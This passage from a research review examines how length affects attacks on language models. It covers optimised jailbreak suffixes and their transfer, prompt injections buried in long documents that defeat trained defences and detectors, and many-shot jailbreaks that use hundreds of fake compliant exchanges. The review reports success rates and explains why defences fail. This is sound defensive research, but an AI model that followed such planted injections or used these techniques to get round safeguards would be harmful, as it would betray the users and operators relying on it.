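An outside attacker often cannot inspect the model behind an application, but can optimise a string on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model they were optimised for, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

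The researchers suggest that longer strings fit quirks of the original model, such as the way it splits text into tokens, while shorter ones rely on weaknesses that models share. If so, a length cap would do little against transferred attacks, whose best strings are already short. The evidence is thin, though. The success rates in the paper's main tests are consistent with a test set of only 41 requests. If the length test used the same set, a ten-percentage-point difference would be about four requests.

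This 2026 experiment also used closed models from 2023 and 2024. Few length tests have used current frontier models, partly because their developers do not release the weights that many search methods need. The results for older models show how length and search interact, but they do not establish a reliable token threshold for newer models.

### Tests on prompt injection itself

Little of this research varies length in prompt injection. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in text marked as data. The defences' developers had tested them against a malicious instruction followed by 20 optimised tokens. A standard search method succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign.

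Pandya and colleagues then used a new method that steers the model's attention towards the injected instruction. With 25 optimised tokens, it succeeded against SecAlign in 75% of cases on a Mistral model and 57% on Llama 3. Most of this jump cannot be attributed to the five extra tokens, because the search method changed too. A separate test varied the length from 20 to 35 tokens and found that success generally rose for both the old method and the new one, which reached up to 80%. This is direct evidence that more optimised tokens can help an injection, but the test covered a range of only 15 tokens, so it is unclear whether success would continue to rise at 100 tokens or fall as it did on Gemma-7B.

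In *Claudini*, a better search algorithm raised injection success without lengthening the attack string. The target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist injections, and the attack had to make it output one chosen word. The best earlier method succeeded on 82% of 50 test instructions (95% interval 69% to 90%), while an algorithm written by Claude succeeded on all 50 (93% to 100%). Claude had developed the algorithm on other, smaller models with random target outputs, so the gain did not depend on tailoring the algorithm to this defence.

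These injection tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker. Pandya and colleagues gave their attacker the model's weights and the full text of its input, and *Claudini* also needed access to the weights. Someone planting text on a web page would rarely know what the user will ask or what else the model will read. A string might have to be longer to work across many possible inputs, but these experiments did not measure that.

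The length needed may also depend on the required output. Forcing a model to write one word resembles a jailbreak search, but an injection against an agent must produce a correctly structured tool call, as *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out. To send an email to a particular address, for example, the model must use the right tool and reproduce the address. The shortest successful jailbreaks therefore probably underestimate the length such an injection needs.

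### The shortest length the evidence supports

If a search finds a string that works, its length was enough for that model and task, but a failed search cannot establish a minimum length because a better search might succeed. For jailbreaks, one to three added tokens were enough on weakly protected models, and 20 were often enough on Llama 2-7B. Both counts exclude the harmful request, which the user had already written.

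An injection's payload is longer than its optimised part because it must also include the attacker's request. Against the defended models that Pandya and colleagues tested, a written instruction plus about 25 optimised tokens was enough for an attacker with full access. The evidence therefore doesn't support a minimum payload length above a few dozen tokens, provided the instruction is short. A length limit low enough to block such a payload would also block most ordinary emails.

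## Experiments that add harmless text around the same injection

An injection of a few dozen tokens can succeed, and the attacker often has no control over how much harmless text surrounds it. The same planted paragraph might sit in a three-line email or a 40-page report. To measure the effect of this text, an experiment has to change only the amount of harmless text and keep the payload, the user's task and the model the same. If the attack success rate falls as the document grows, long documents offer some protection. If it rises, a length limit could help even when the payload fits easily within it.

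Two studies from 2026 come close to this design. In both, extra text made little difference to attacks on undefended models but badly weakened some defences that had worked on short text.

### From an abstract to a full paper

Liu and colleagues created LongPIBench because most earlier benchmarks used inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens. Each of its four tasks has 100 synthetic documents, which GPT-5 wrote piece by piece so that they stayed coherent over thousands of tokens. Each task also has real documents: papers rejected by a machine-learning conference, résumés from a job site, code changes from GitHub, and emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers attacked eight models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4.1, and tested the defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

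For the length test, they gave the model a paper's abstract, the abstract plus two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. Their default injection for paper review is about 130 words long, so it would make up roughly 40% of the text if the abstract had 200 words. In a paper of 7,500 words it would make up less than 2%. They compared an undefended model with six defences:

- Instructional prevention tells the model in advance to ignore any instructions in the document.
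- Delimiters mark where the untrusted text begins and ends.
- The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after the document.
- SecInfer has the model produce several responses along different lines of reasoning.
- PromptLocate looks for the injected passage in a document that a detector has flagged, so that the application can remove it.
- Meta-SecAlign 8B is a version of the Llama model that its developers trained to ignore injections.

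The table shows the ASRs. The last column comes from a separate test on paper review.

| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | "Full paper" in the length test | Full papers, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Instructional | 93% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 91% | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 90% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
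| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 45% | 56% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 78% | 100% |

The "full paper" figures in the length test appear to be a mistake. All seven equal the averages across the benchmark's four tasks, so they mix papers with résumés, code and emails. The last column is a fairer comparison, though not an exact one, because the length test changed the instruction slightly to ask for a judgement of only the sections supplied. The figures rise in both columns, but more in the last, from 13% to 56% for PromptLocate and from 0% to 100% for Meta-SecAlign 8B. With 100 papers, chance could explain PromptLocate's change from 13% to 19%, but not either of these larger rises.

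Almost all of Meta-SecAlign's collapse happened between two extra sections and the full paper. The experiment tested only three lengths, so it can't show whether the defence weakened gradually over that range or failed at a particular length. The model gave a high score to 15% of clean papers, so its baseline explains only a small part of the 100%.

PromptLocate depends on a detector called DataSentinel, which flagged every attacked paper. The attacks that succeeded must therefore have gotten past the later step, which finds and removes the injected text.

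The undefended model was already almost as vulnerable as it could be on abstracts, so length could not have made it much more vulnerable. Length could have made the model much less vulnerable, but it did not.

#### Other documents and detectors

Meta-SecAlign 8B also did badly on the other synthetic documents, with an ASR of 100% on résumés, 71% on code and 40% on emails. On real résumés, it did worse than no defence, with an ASR of 100% compared with 42% for the ordinary Llama model. PromptLocate had an ASR of 87% on real papers but 23% to 31% on the other real documents.

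The exact size of some of these effects is uncertain because results for the same model and attack differ. In the defence tests on synthetic documents, the undefended rates are 97% for email and 94% for code, but the benchmark's main results are 70% and 87%.

Liu and colleagues also ran nine detectors on whole documents. On the synthetic papers, three detectors flagged every paper, attacked or clean, and two flagged none. Attention Tracker, which looks for unusual attention patterns inside a model, missed 3% of attacks but wrongly flagged 43% of clean papers. The study had no short versions for comparison, so these results don't show that length caused the errors.

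The same problem affects a comparison with three older benchmarks, on which SecInfer, PromptLocate and Meta-SecAlign 8B all kept the ASR at 1% or below. The older benchmarks have different tasks as well as shorter inputs. The attack probably differed too. Liu and colleagues describe it as a combination of stock phrases throughout, but that attack averaged only about 65% on the undefended Llama model across the LongPIBench tasks, while the comparison lists 98%. SecInfer also failed 92% of the time on an abstract alone, so document length does not explain the whole gap.

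### Short and long versions of the same question

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. Its dataset, LC-Inj-SQuAD, has 694 questions, each with a short passage and a long one that contain the same answer. GPT-5.4-mini made the long version by finding the sentence with the answer and expanding the text on each side of it to between 1,500 and 2,000 words on the same topic, without revealing the answer. The long passages average 4,032 words, while earlier studies mostly used passages of 100 to 300 words.

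Phan and colleagues tested three open-weight models with five fixed attacks. Besides the sandwich defence and an instructional warning about malicious content, they tried four other defences. The first is a reminder, placed before the passage, not to follow instructions in it. Spotlight marks the passage as data. RAGDefender groups pieces of text by similarity and removes those that look adversarial. MELON runs the model again with the user's task hidden and raises an alarm if the model behaves the same way.

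The table gives the average ASR across the five attacks, first on the short passages and then on the long ones.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Reminder | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Instructional | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| Spotlight | 74.4% → 61.8% | 56.6% → 58.0% | 61.2% → 52.2% |
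| Sandwich | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |
| RAGDefender | 83.1% → 87.0% | 52.3% → 81.0% | 68.7% → 66.1% |
| MELON | 45.7% → 21.1% | 14.2% → 11.5% | 15.7% → 12.1% |

Without a defence, the average ASR changed by at most five points, and the direction varied by model. Some individual attacks changed more. On the 70B model, the ASR of an attack that uses formatting characters rose from 43% to 58%, while two other attacks had little room to rise because they already succeeded more than 96% of the time on short passages.

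The reminder failed much more badly on the 70B model. For one attack, which imitates the boundary between turns of a conversation, the reminder cut the success rate from 97% to 23% on short passages but only to 89% on long ones. Averaged over all five attacks, the 70B model was slightly more vulnerable on long passages with the reminder than without it.

The reminder did not lose its effect on the other two models, but it had done little for them even on short passages, where it lowered Qwen's ASR by six points and raised the smallest Llama's by almost three. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether length harms a good reminder. Of the three models, only the 70B got substantial protection from the reminder, and it lost all of that protection when the text was longer.

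The sandwich defence, by contrast, had a lower ASR on long passages with all three models. But on the smallest model, the share of correct answers under attack also fell, from 63% to 53%, so part of the improvement may have come from the model following neither the attacker nor the user properly. The same may be true of MELON, whose ASR on that model more than halved while correct answers fell from 13% to 6%.

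The sandwich defence was weaker on long passages than on short ones under an adaptive attack. Phan and colleagues designed this attack to get past their own filter, which keeps the text most relevant to the user's question. The attack places injected text at both ends of the passage. On the 70B model, its success rate against the sandwich defence rose from 16% on short passages to 40% on long ones. The rate rose from 61% to 98% against the reminder, and from 90% to 99% without a defence. The sandwich defence's stability against the five fixed attacks therefore does not guarantee protection against an attacker who chooses a different wording and placement.

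### Long documents without matching short ones

Results from *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for running the same attacks and defences on many datasets, appear to be a counterexample. On Qwen3-4B without a defence, a plain injected instruction succeeded in 50% of cases on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents. On a version with inputs about five times as long, it succeeded in only 14%. The success rate of an attack that combined stock phrases fell from 70% to 33%.

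This difference may not be due to length. The two datasets contain different samples, and GPT-5 wrote a new injected instruction for each one. The pattern was also different for summaries, where the plain instruction succeeded in 92% of cases on short texts and 85% on government reports about ten times as long. The user's task may therefore affect how much protection harmless text gives a model, although success rates did not generally fall on LC-Inj-SQuAD, which also uses questions.

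The difference disappeared when Geng and colleagues used an adaptive attack, in which another model rewrote the injection in different styles and revised it after failures. This attack succeeded every time on both versions of HotpotQA. It had more attempts than the fixed attacks, so its perfect score doesn't mean that a single injection works equally well at both lengths. The result still suggests that any protection from the extra text disappears once the attacker can try again.

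#### Does long text always defeat a trained defence?

Other tests show that Meta-SecAlign can resist injections in long documents. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted injections at random places in six kinds of long input, using a benchmark that covers inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Against stock attack phrases, Meta-SecAlign had an ASR of 0% on government reports and collections of news articles, but 58% on questions about research papers and 56% on HotpotQA.

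The attacker in these tests wanted the model to give a chosen answer. This goal resembles the user's own task when the user asks a question, which may be why the defence did worse on questions. The *PIArena* results are consistent with this idea. In those tests, the attacker wanted phishing links, advertisements or false error messages, and the same kind of attack had an ASR of at most 1% against Meta-SecAlign on the two question-answering datasets but 37% on news articles. The models and injections may also have differed in other ways, but documents of similar length did not produce similar failures.

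PromptLocate also did much better here than in LongPIBench. Geng and colleagues measured an ASR of no more than 5% on all six datasets. But responses took more than ten minutes on average with the defence, compared with about ten seconds without it, and accuracy on a clean retrieval task fell from 100% to 27% because PromptLocate removed so much harmless text. The two evaluations also used different injections, so a defence's ASR on one set of long documents does not reliably predict its ASR on another.

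### Why extra text would weaken a defence

Phan and colleagues attribute the reminder's failure to dilution, meaning that the reminder loses influence as it becomes a smaller part of the input. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of dilution and position in their own results, and they point out that both could contribute. The two terms can also overlap. *FocuSFT* (2026), which proposes a method for training models on long inputs, defines attention dilution broadly enough to include the extra attention models give to text in favoured positions.

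#### What dilution can explain

Attention gives dilution a precise meaning. When a model produces a token, it assigns a score z to each token it can read. The share of attention that goes to a set of tokens S, such as a safety instruction, is

A(S) = Σ exp(z_i) over the tokens in S ÷ Σ exp(z_i) over all tokens.

More text adds terms to the denominator, so the original tokens' share of attention falls if their scores stay the same. But *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that added context can change those scores too, so the formula alone does not prove that a safety instruction must receive less attention in a longer input.

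Even when the shares fall, dilution does not necessarily help the attacker. Suppose the injection receives 20% of the attention, a reminder 10% and the carrier text 70%. If added text makes the total weight ten times larger, the injection's share falls to 2% and the reminder's to 1%, so the injection still has twice the reminder's share. If the model follows whichever instruction has more influence, equal dilution should leave the outcome unchanged. This prediction fits the undefended results well, but it doesn't explain why the reminder stopped working on the 70B model.

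Dilution is a better explanation for detectors, which have to decide whether a document contains anything suspicious. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) spread a fixed number of harmful sentences through the prompt and added harmless ones. The model became worse at detecting the harmful sentences. A shift towards one end of the input probably didn't cause this, because the harmful sentences were spread throughout.

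*LongGuard* (2026) measured attention in six guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler increased the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of attention on the unsafe text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. The unsafe text's share of the tokens fell much further, to about 1/128 of its original value.

A detector can also fail on long documents even when it still usually scores attacked documents higher than clean ones. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector that scores small windows of text and judges the document by its highest-scoring window. The payload was always at the midpoint, and each length had 500 clean documents and 500 attacked ones. As document length increased from 20 words to 2,000, the chance that an attacked document scored higher than a clean one fell only from 100% to 99.8%. But with a fixed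 alarm threshold, the detector flagged every clean document of 2,000 words.

A longer document has more windows, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. If each window independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole document would be about 10% with 10 windows and 98% with 400. A higher threshold for longer documents would prevent some of these false alarms, but at 2,000 words, a threshold low enough to catch every attack would still flag 30% of clean documents.

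#### What position can explain

The position of each defence could explain the 70B results. The reminder comes before the passage, so 4,000 words of text separate it from the answer. The sandwich defence puts the user's task after the passage, so extra text does not move it further from the answer. Both defences take up a smaller share of a longer input, so that alone would not explain why only the reminder failed against the fixed attacks.

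This is still weak evidence for position, because the defences also differ in content, with one giving a warning and the other repeating the task. The distance between the last injection and the repeated task also can't be the whole explanation. The adaptive attack put injected text at the end of both the short and long passages, close to the repeated task, yet it succeeded more often on the long ones. The answer to the user's question was also harder to find in the long passages, which may have made the attacker's request relatively easier to follow.

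Training may also matter. Geng and colleagues argue that existing defences suit short inputs, and suggest that one trained filter did badly on long documents because it did not generalise to them. Meta-SecAlign might have a similar weakness. Retraining it on long examples and repeating the abstract-to-paper test would show how much of the rise from 0% to 100% comes from a lack of training on long inputs.

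#### Separating dilution from position

Liu and colleagues say that distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring attention or the model's internal representations. Changing where the filler goes would also help. Putting 4,000 harmless words before the trusted instruction lengthens the input without changing the distances between the instruction, the injection and the answer. If a defence weakens in this arrangement, the cause is something other than those distances, such as dilution or an unfamiliar input length.

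The experimenter could then move the same 4,000 words to just before or just after the injection. All three inputs would have the same length and payload share, so only the arrangement could explain any difference in results. Testing the same reminder before and after the document would remove the difference in wording between the reminder and sandwich defences.

The right fix would depend on the cause. If distance is the main problem, repeating the warning after the document might restore the protection without shortening the input. If the cause is dilution or an unfamiliar length, developers would need to shorten the inputs or train the defence on longer ones.

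## Experiments with many demonstrations in one prompt

In a many-shot attack, the long text is itself the attack, rather than harmless text around an injection as in the previous experiments. The attacker writes dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant does something the real model should refuse to do, then adds one last request. Each exchange, or shot, gives a different example of the behaviour, unlike the extra copies of one instruction that had no visible effect on paper reviewers. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The attacker hopes the model will learn to comply in the same way.

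### Success by number of shots

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, scaled up an attack that earlier researchers had tried with only a few demonstrations. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They generated the demonstrations with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones, then shuffled the exchanges and formatted them as a dialogue. They tried to get the tested models to answer harmful requests, such as ones about weapons or disinformation, to give yes-or-no answers that suggest a malevolent personality, or to reply to ordinary questions with insults.

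Against Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 shots and worked consistently, though not every time, with 256. A 205-shot prompt succeeded for 61% of the requests about deception. For harmful requests, the success rate had not levelled off even with the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the malevolent answers.

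The variety of the demonstrations also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker therefore doesn't need examples of the exact behaviour, provided the examples are diverse.

Adding a second jailbreak, written in ordinary language, to each demonstration reduced the number of demonstrations needed. A machine-optimised suffix helped a great deal when the prompt had no demonstrations but much less in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix worked only at a particular place in the prompt, and each added demonstration moved the suffix.

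### The power law

When an attack rarely works, counting successes can miss large improvements. If more shots raise the chance of success from one in a million to one in ten thousand, 100 trials will probably show no successes in either case. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful responses, which is −log P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to that exact response. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1% gives an NLL of 4.6 and 50% gives 0.7, so a lower NLL means a more likely response.

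The average NLL followed a power law in the number of shots, n:

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that remains however many shots the attacker adds. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α and an intercept determined by C.

Suppose K is zero, α is 0.5, C is 10 and the harmful response is a single word. With 100 shots, the NLL is 10 ÷ √100 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 37%. If training doubles C to 20, the same 100 shots give an NLL of 2, or 14%. To get back to 37%, the attacker needs 400 shots, four times as many, because 20 ÷ √400 = 1. In general, doubling C multiplies the required number of shots by 2^(1/α). Training that instead halved α to 0.25 and left C at 10 would raise the requirement from 100 shots to 10,000.

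The training that Anil and colleagues tried did not reduce α. Ordinary safety training raised C, so the model became less likely to give a harmful response with no demonstrations, but each further demonstration still helped the attacker. The same happened when they trained models to respond harmlessly to attacks of up to ten shots and tested them on up to 30. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's shorter account of the research, describes the result as a delay, because the harmful answers eventually appeared. The delay could still protect a model if its context window fills before the attack succeeds, but combining the attack with another jailbreak can shorten the delay. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had steeper curves, so attacks on them tended to need fewer shots.

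A falling NLL doesn't always lead to successful attacks. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NLL on Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as shots were added, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. One possible reason is that the NLL of a long response is the sum of its tokens' NLLs, so demonstrations could lower the total by making the style and format of a harmful answer more predictable, even if the model still begins its own answer with a refusal.

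In the original study, changing the prompt defended against the attack better than training did. When Anil and colleagues put a warning about jailbreaks before and after the 205-shot prompt, the attack's success rate on deception fell from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt lowered it only to 54%. They left the question of how much the warning harms ordinary use for later work.

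### Long prompts without harmful examples

More shots also make a prompt longer, so the original curves don't show how much of the effect comes from length. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and shot count with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 harmful requests that models refused without demonstrations, and tested several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each prompt began with either an ordinary instruction to be helpful or a jailbreak instruction. The table shows the ASR on two models with harmful demonstrations of about 250 tokens each. The "role" columns are for a jailbreak that told the model to play an unrestricted AI.

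| Shots | Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-70B, role | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 44% | 2% | 21% |
| 2 | 0% | 49% | 0% | 6% |
| 8 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| 32 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| 128 | 6% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| 256 | 4% | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| 512 | 78% | 88% | 92% | 87% |

Kim and colleagues describe three phases: attack success rises at roughly 512 to 1,024 tokens, declines, and rebounds near the maximum length. The first two phases appeared mainly with the jailbreak instructions. The rebound did not always occur. With the ordinary instruction and 512 shots, the ASR was 4% on Qwen2.5-72B and zero on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. A single power law cannot describe a success rate that rises, falls and then jumps from 4% to 88%.

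To compare the effects of length and number of shots, the researchers filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long demonstrations, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR at full length was 92% with long demonstrations, 87% with medium ones and 64% with short ones. With 128 shots of each, it was 92% for long demonstrations, 4% for medium ones and 2% for short ones. Length mattered more than the number of shots for this model.

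The results for Llama-3.1-70B are less consistent. At full length, the ASR was at least 80% with all three kinds of demonstration, which again suggests that length matters. But 128 short demonstrations, totaling about 8,000 tokens, succeeded 68% of the time, while 128 medium ones, at four times the length, succeeded only 4% of the time. Length was therefore not the only factor, although Kim and colleagues call it the primary one.

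The content of the text made little difference. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Essays, meaningless placeholder text and a single exchange repeated hundreds of times could also weaken refusals. The topic of the harmful examples had no consistent effect, unlike on Claude 2.0.

All of these comparisons used the role instruction, however, so the filler made an existing jailbreak more effective rather than breaking down refusals by itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved differently. The ASR was 13% with no examples and 3% with one harmless exchange repeated 512 times. Repeating one harmful exchange 512 times cut the ASR from 14% to 1%.

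The way Kim and colleagues judged responses adds some doubt about the rebound. They had GPT-4o label each response as safe or unsafe, with instructions that focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. A model near the limit of its context window might agree to a request and then write something useless. The high rates at 128,000 tokens are therefore good evidence that models often failed to refuse, but weaker evidence that the attacker got a usable answer.

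### Why demonstrations accumulate

Anil and colleagues argue that many-shot attacks work through ordinary in-context learning. On harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, performance improved with more examples, following the same kind of power law. Larger models often learn faster from examples, which would also explain why they needed fewer examples to give harmful answers.

#### Examples as evidence

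*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference. In this account, a model starts with a prior probability for each task it might be doing, and every example shifts those probabilities. Safety training makes the unwanted behaviour unlikely at the start but leaves the model able to produce it. The researchers suppressed behaviours in small GPT-2 models by further training, then brought them back with demonstrations. Their Bayesian formula fitted the results about as accurately as earlier scaling laws.

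The simplest version of this idea has only two possibilities, a safe assistant and a harmful one. If r is how many times more likely each demonstration is under the harmful possibility, then

odds after n shots = starting odds × r^n

With starting odds of one to a million and r = 2, 20 demonstrations bring the odds to about even. Training that makes the starting odds 1,000 times lower raises the number of demonstrations needed by only about ten. In the power-law example, by contrast, training multiplied the number needed. The two formulas can look alike over a limited range but give very different forecasts for longer prompts.

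#### Examples as a small training update

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compare demonstrations to a small dose of harmful training. In ordinary training, a program calculates how each weight should change to make an example's answer more likely, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Demonstrations in a prompt leave the stored weights alone, but attention lets them alter how the model processes the final request. Chen and colleagues argue that the result approximates a training update:

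ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L_i

Here Z(x) is the model's internal representation of request x, L_i is the error on demonstration i, N is the number of demonstrations, η is the size of the update, and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's weights. ∇L_i describes how the weights must change to fit demonstration i, and ∇Z(x) converts that change into a shift in the representation of x.

Chen and colleagues looked for this shift in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As they increased the number of shots from 1 to 16, the representation of the same harmful request moved step by step from the region typical of harmful prompts to that of harmless ones. This supports the idea that the effect of demonstrations accumulates. But the formula does not explain the accumulation, because dividing by N turns the sum into an average. If the demonstrations are similar, the average stays about the same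 however many there are, unless η grows with N.

#### What the filler results complicate

Neither meaningless text nor harmless questions and answers give a model an example of a harmful answer to learn from. Kim and colleagues suggest that a long run of answered questions may teach the model to answer whatever comes next. That could explain the effect of the harmless exchanges, but not that of the essays or placeholder text. Alternatively, safety training may work less well on inputs much longer than those used in training.

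Length can't explain everything either. Anil and colleagues used long sets of both narrow and diverse demonstrations, but only the diverse ones got Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception. Learning from examples and a general weakness in long prompts could both play a role, and models may differ in which affects them more.

A test on Llama-3.1-8B supports this view. Harmful demonstrations increased the ASR on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, but harmless ones did not. The instruction-trained version resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported using training to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. That training may have reduced how much the model learns from harmful examples without fixing its separate weakness with long prompts, and may even have made that weakness worse.

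### Mitigations and their costs

#### Training against the attack

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result from training than the original study, which Panickssery co-authored. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate response, normal conversations, and simple pattern-learning tasks. In half of the attacks, the invented exchanges used the real role markers from the model's chat template. The other half used imitation markers made of ordinary text, as an attacker would have to if the application removed the real ones.

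The training flattened the curve instead of only raising it. On insults, the slope changed from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra shots no longer helped the attack. With 48 shots and the real markers, two model judges found 96% and 97% of the original model's responses inappropriate, compared with 0% and 3% after training. On one set of harmful requests, the two judges' rates fell from 44% and 46% to 2%.

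Ackerman and Panickssery think the imitation markers in their training data explain their result, but the length of the training examples may be just as important. Their attacks had up to 49 or 65 shots in training, depending on the behaviour, and at most 48 in testing. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, so some of their test attacks were longer than any in training. The newer result may therefore show only that training works up to the lengths it covers.

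On one set of harmful requests, the slope was still negative after training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that attacks on it would begin to succeed at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this too long to use because it was four times the context window they gave for the model. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model with 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could use a 32,000-token prompt.

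The training had small drawbacks for ordinary use. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn a new pattern from examples. Its score on a conversation benchmark fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But when two judges compared answers in ordinary chatbot conversations side by side, both preferred the original model 53% of the time, while one preferred the trained model 22% of the time and the other 18%. The trained model's answers had lost some of the explanatory style that the judges seemed to like.

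#### Adding one refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues propose SafeEnd, a defence that leaves the model unchanged. After the user's request, the application adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal. The table shows the ASR of the many-shot attack on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
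| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The number of shots behind these figures is unclear. Chen and colleagues label them as 32-shot results, but elsewhere they report that Llama reached 63.5% at 64 shots and that Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The undefended rates may be the highest from several shot counts. The defence helps either way. In a separate test from 32 to 256 shots, which replaced the two closed models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, they report rates of no more than about 4% with it for any of the four models.

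SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary tasks. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. On one test of harmless prompts, its refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, while training it with a different defence, MUSE, raised the rate from 9.0% to 28.0%. On another test of harmless prompts, Qwen's refusal rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% with SafeEnd.

The refusal's position greatly affected the ASR. On Llama, the ASR was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations and 4.2% with it at the end. The weak effect at the start resembles the drop from 61% to 54% that Anil and colleagues found when they placed refusals before the attack. Their successful warning appeared both before and after the attack.

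Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd as a training update in the opposite direction, which moves the harmful request's representation back to where it started. This can't be literally true of a model with causal masking, because a refusal placed after the request cannot change the request's representation, only what the model computes afterwards, including its answer. Recency is a simpler explanation that fits the position results.

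Some of the measured improvement might also come from how the judge counted successes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that a many-shot prompt already contains hundreds of harmful answers, so a judge that checks only for harmful content may count text copied from the prompt as a new answer. Chen and colleagues used a harmful-content classifier as their main judge, so copied text could have raised the undefended rates.

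### Models released in 2026

Most published tests of newer models use far fewer demonstrations. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le et al., 2026) tested a 30-shot attack with 520 harmful requests. The attack never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) or GPT-5 (2025). It succeeded 25.4% of the time on Qwen3 235B and 2.3% on DeepSeek V3.2, both open-weight models from 2025.

Zero successes in 520 attempts means the true success rate at 30 shots is probably below 1%, but the rate could be higher with more shots. Suppose the rate at 30 shots is 0.1%, too low for this test to detect reliably, and it follows the power law from the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and no floor. The rate would then be about 9% at 256 shots and 30% at 1,000. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 could mean that more shots no longer help, or that the attack needs more of them. A test with hundreds of shots would be needed to tell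 which.

The format of the examples can matter more than their number. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found that a few harmful examples written as plain questions and answers failed in all 50 attempts on GPT-5.4, while the same examples in another format worked 58% of the time. A model's resistance to the standard many-shot format is therefore weak evidence that it resists demonstrations in general.

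### Demonstrations planted in a document

Anil and colleagues mention indirect prompt injection as a possible use of long contexts, such as an attacker hiding harmful content in a textbook that a model then reads, but they did not test it. In their experiments, the attacker wrote the whole prompt, including the final request, whereas someone who plants demonstrations in a document doesn't choose what the user asks.

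The insult experiments come closest to this situation. The final question was an ordinary one, such as how to buy a guitar, and the demonstrations changed how the model answered it. With enough demonstrations, Claude 2.0 adopted the insults almost completely. Planted examples could plausibly change the tone or slant of an answer in the same way, without the user's cooperation. The results on harmful requests are less relevant, because most users of a document assistant will never ask for anything the model should refuse.

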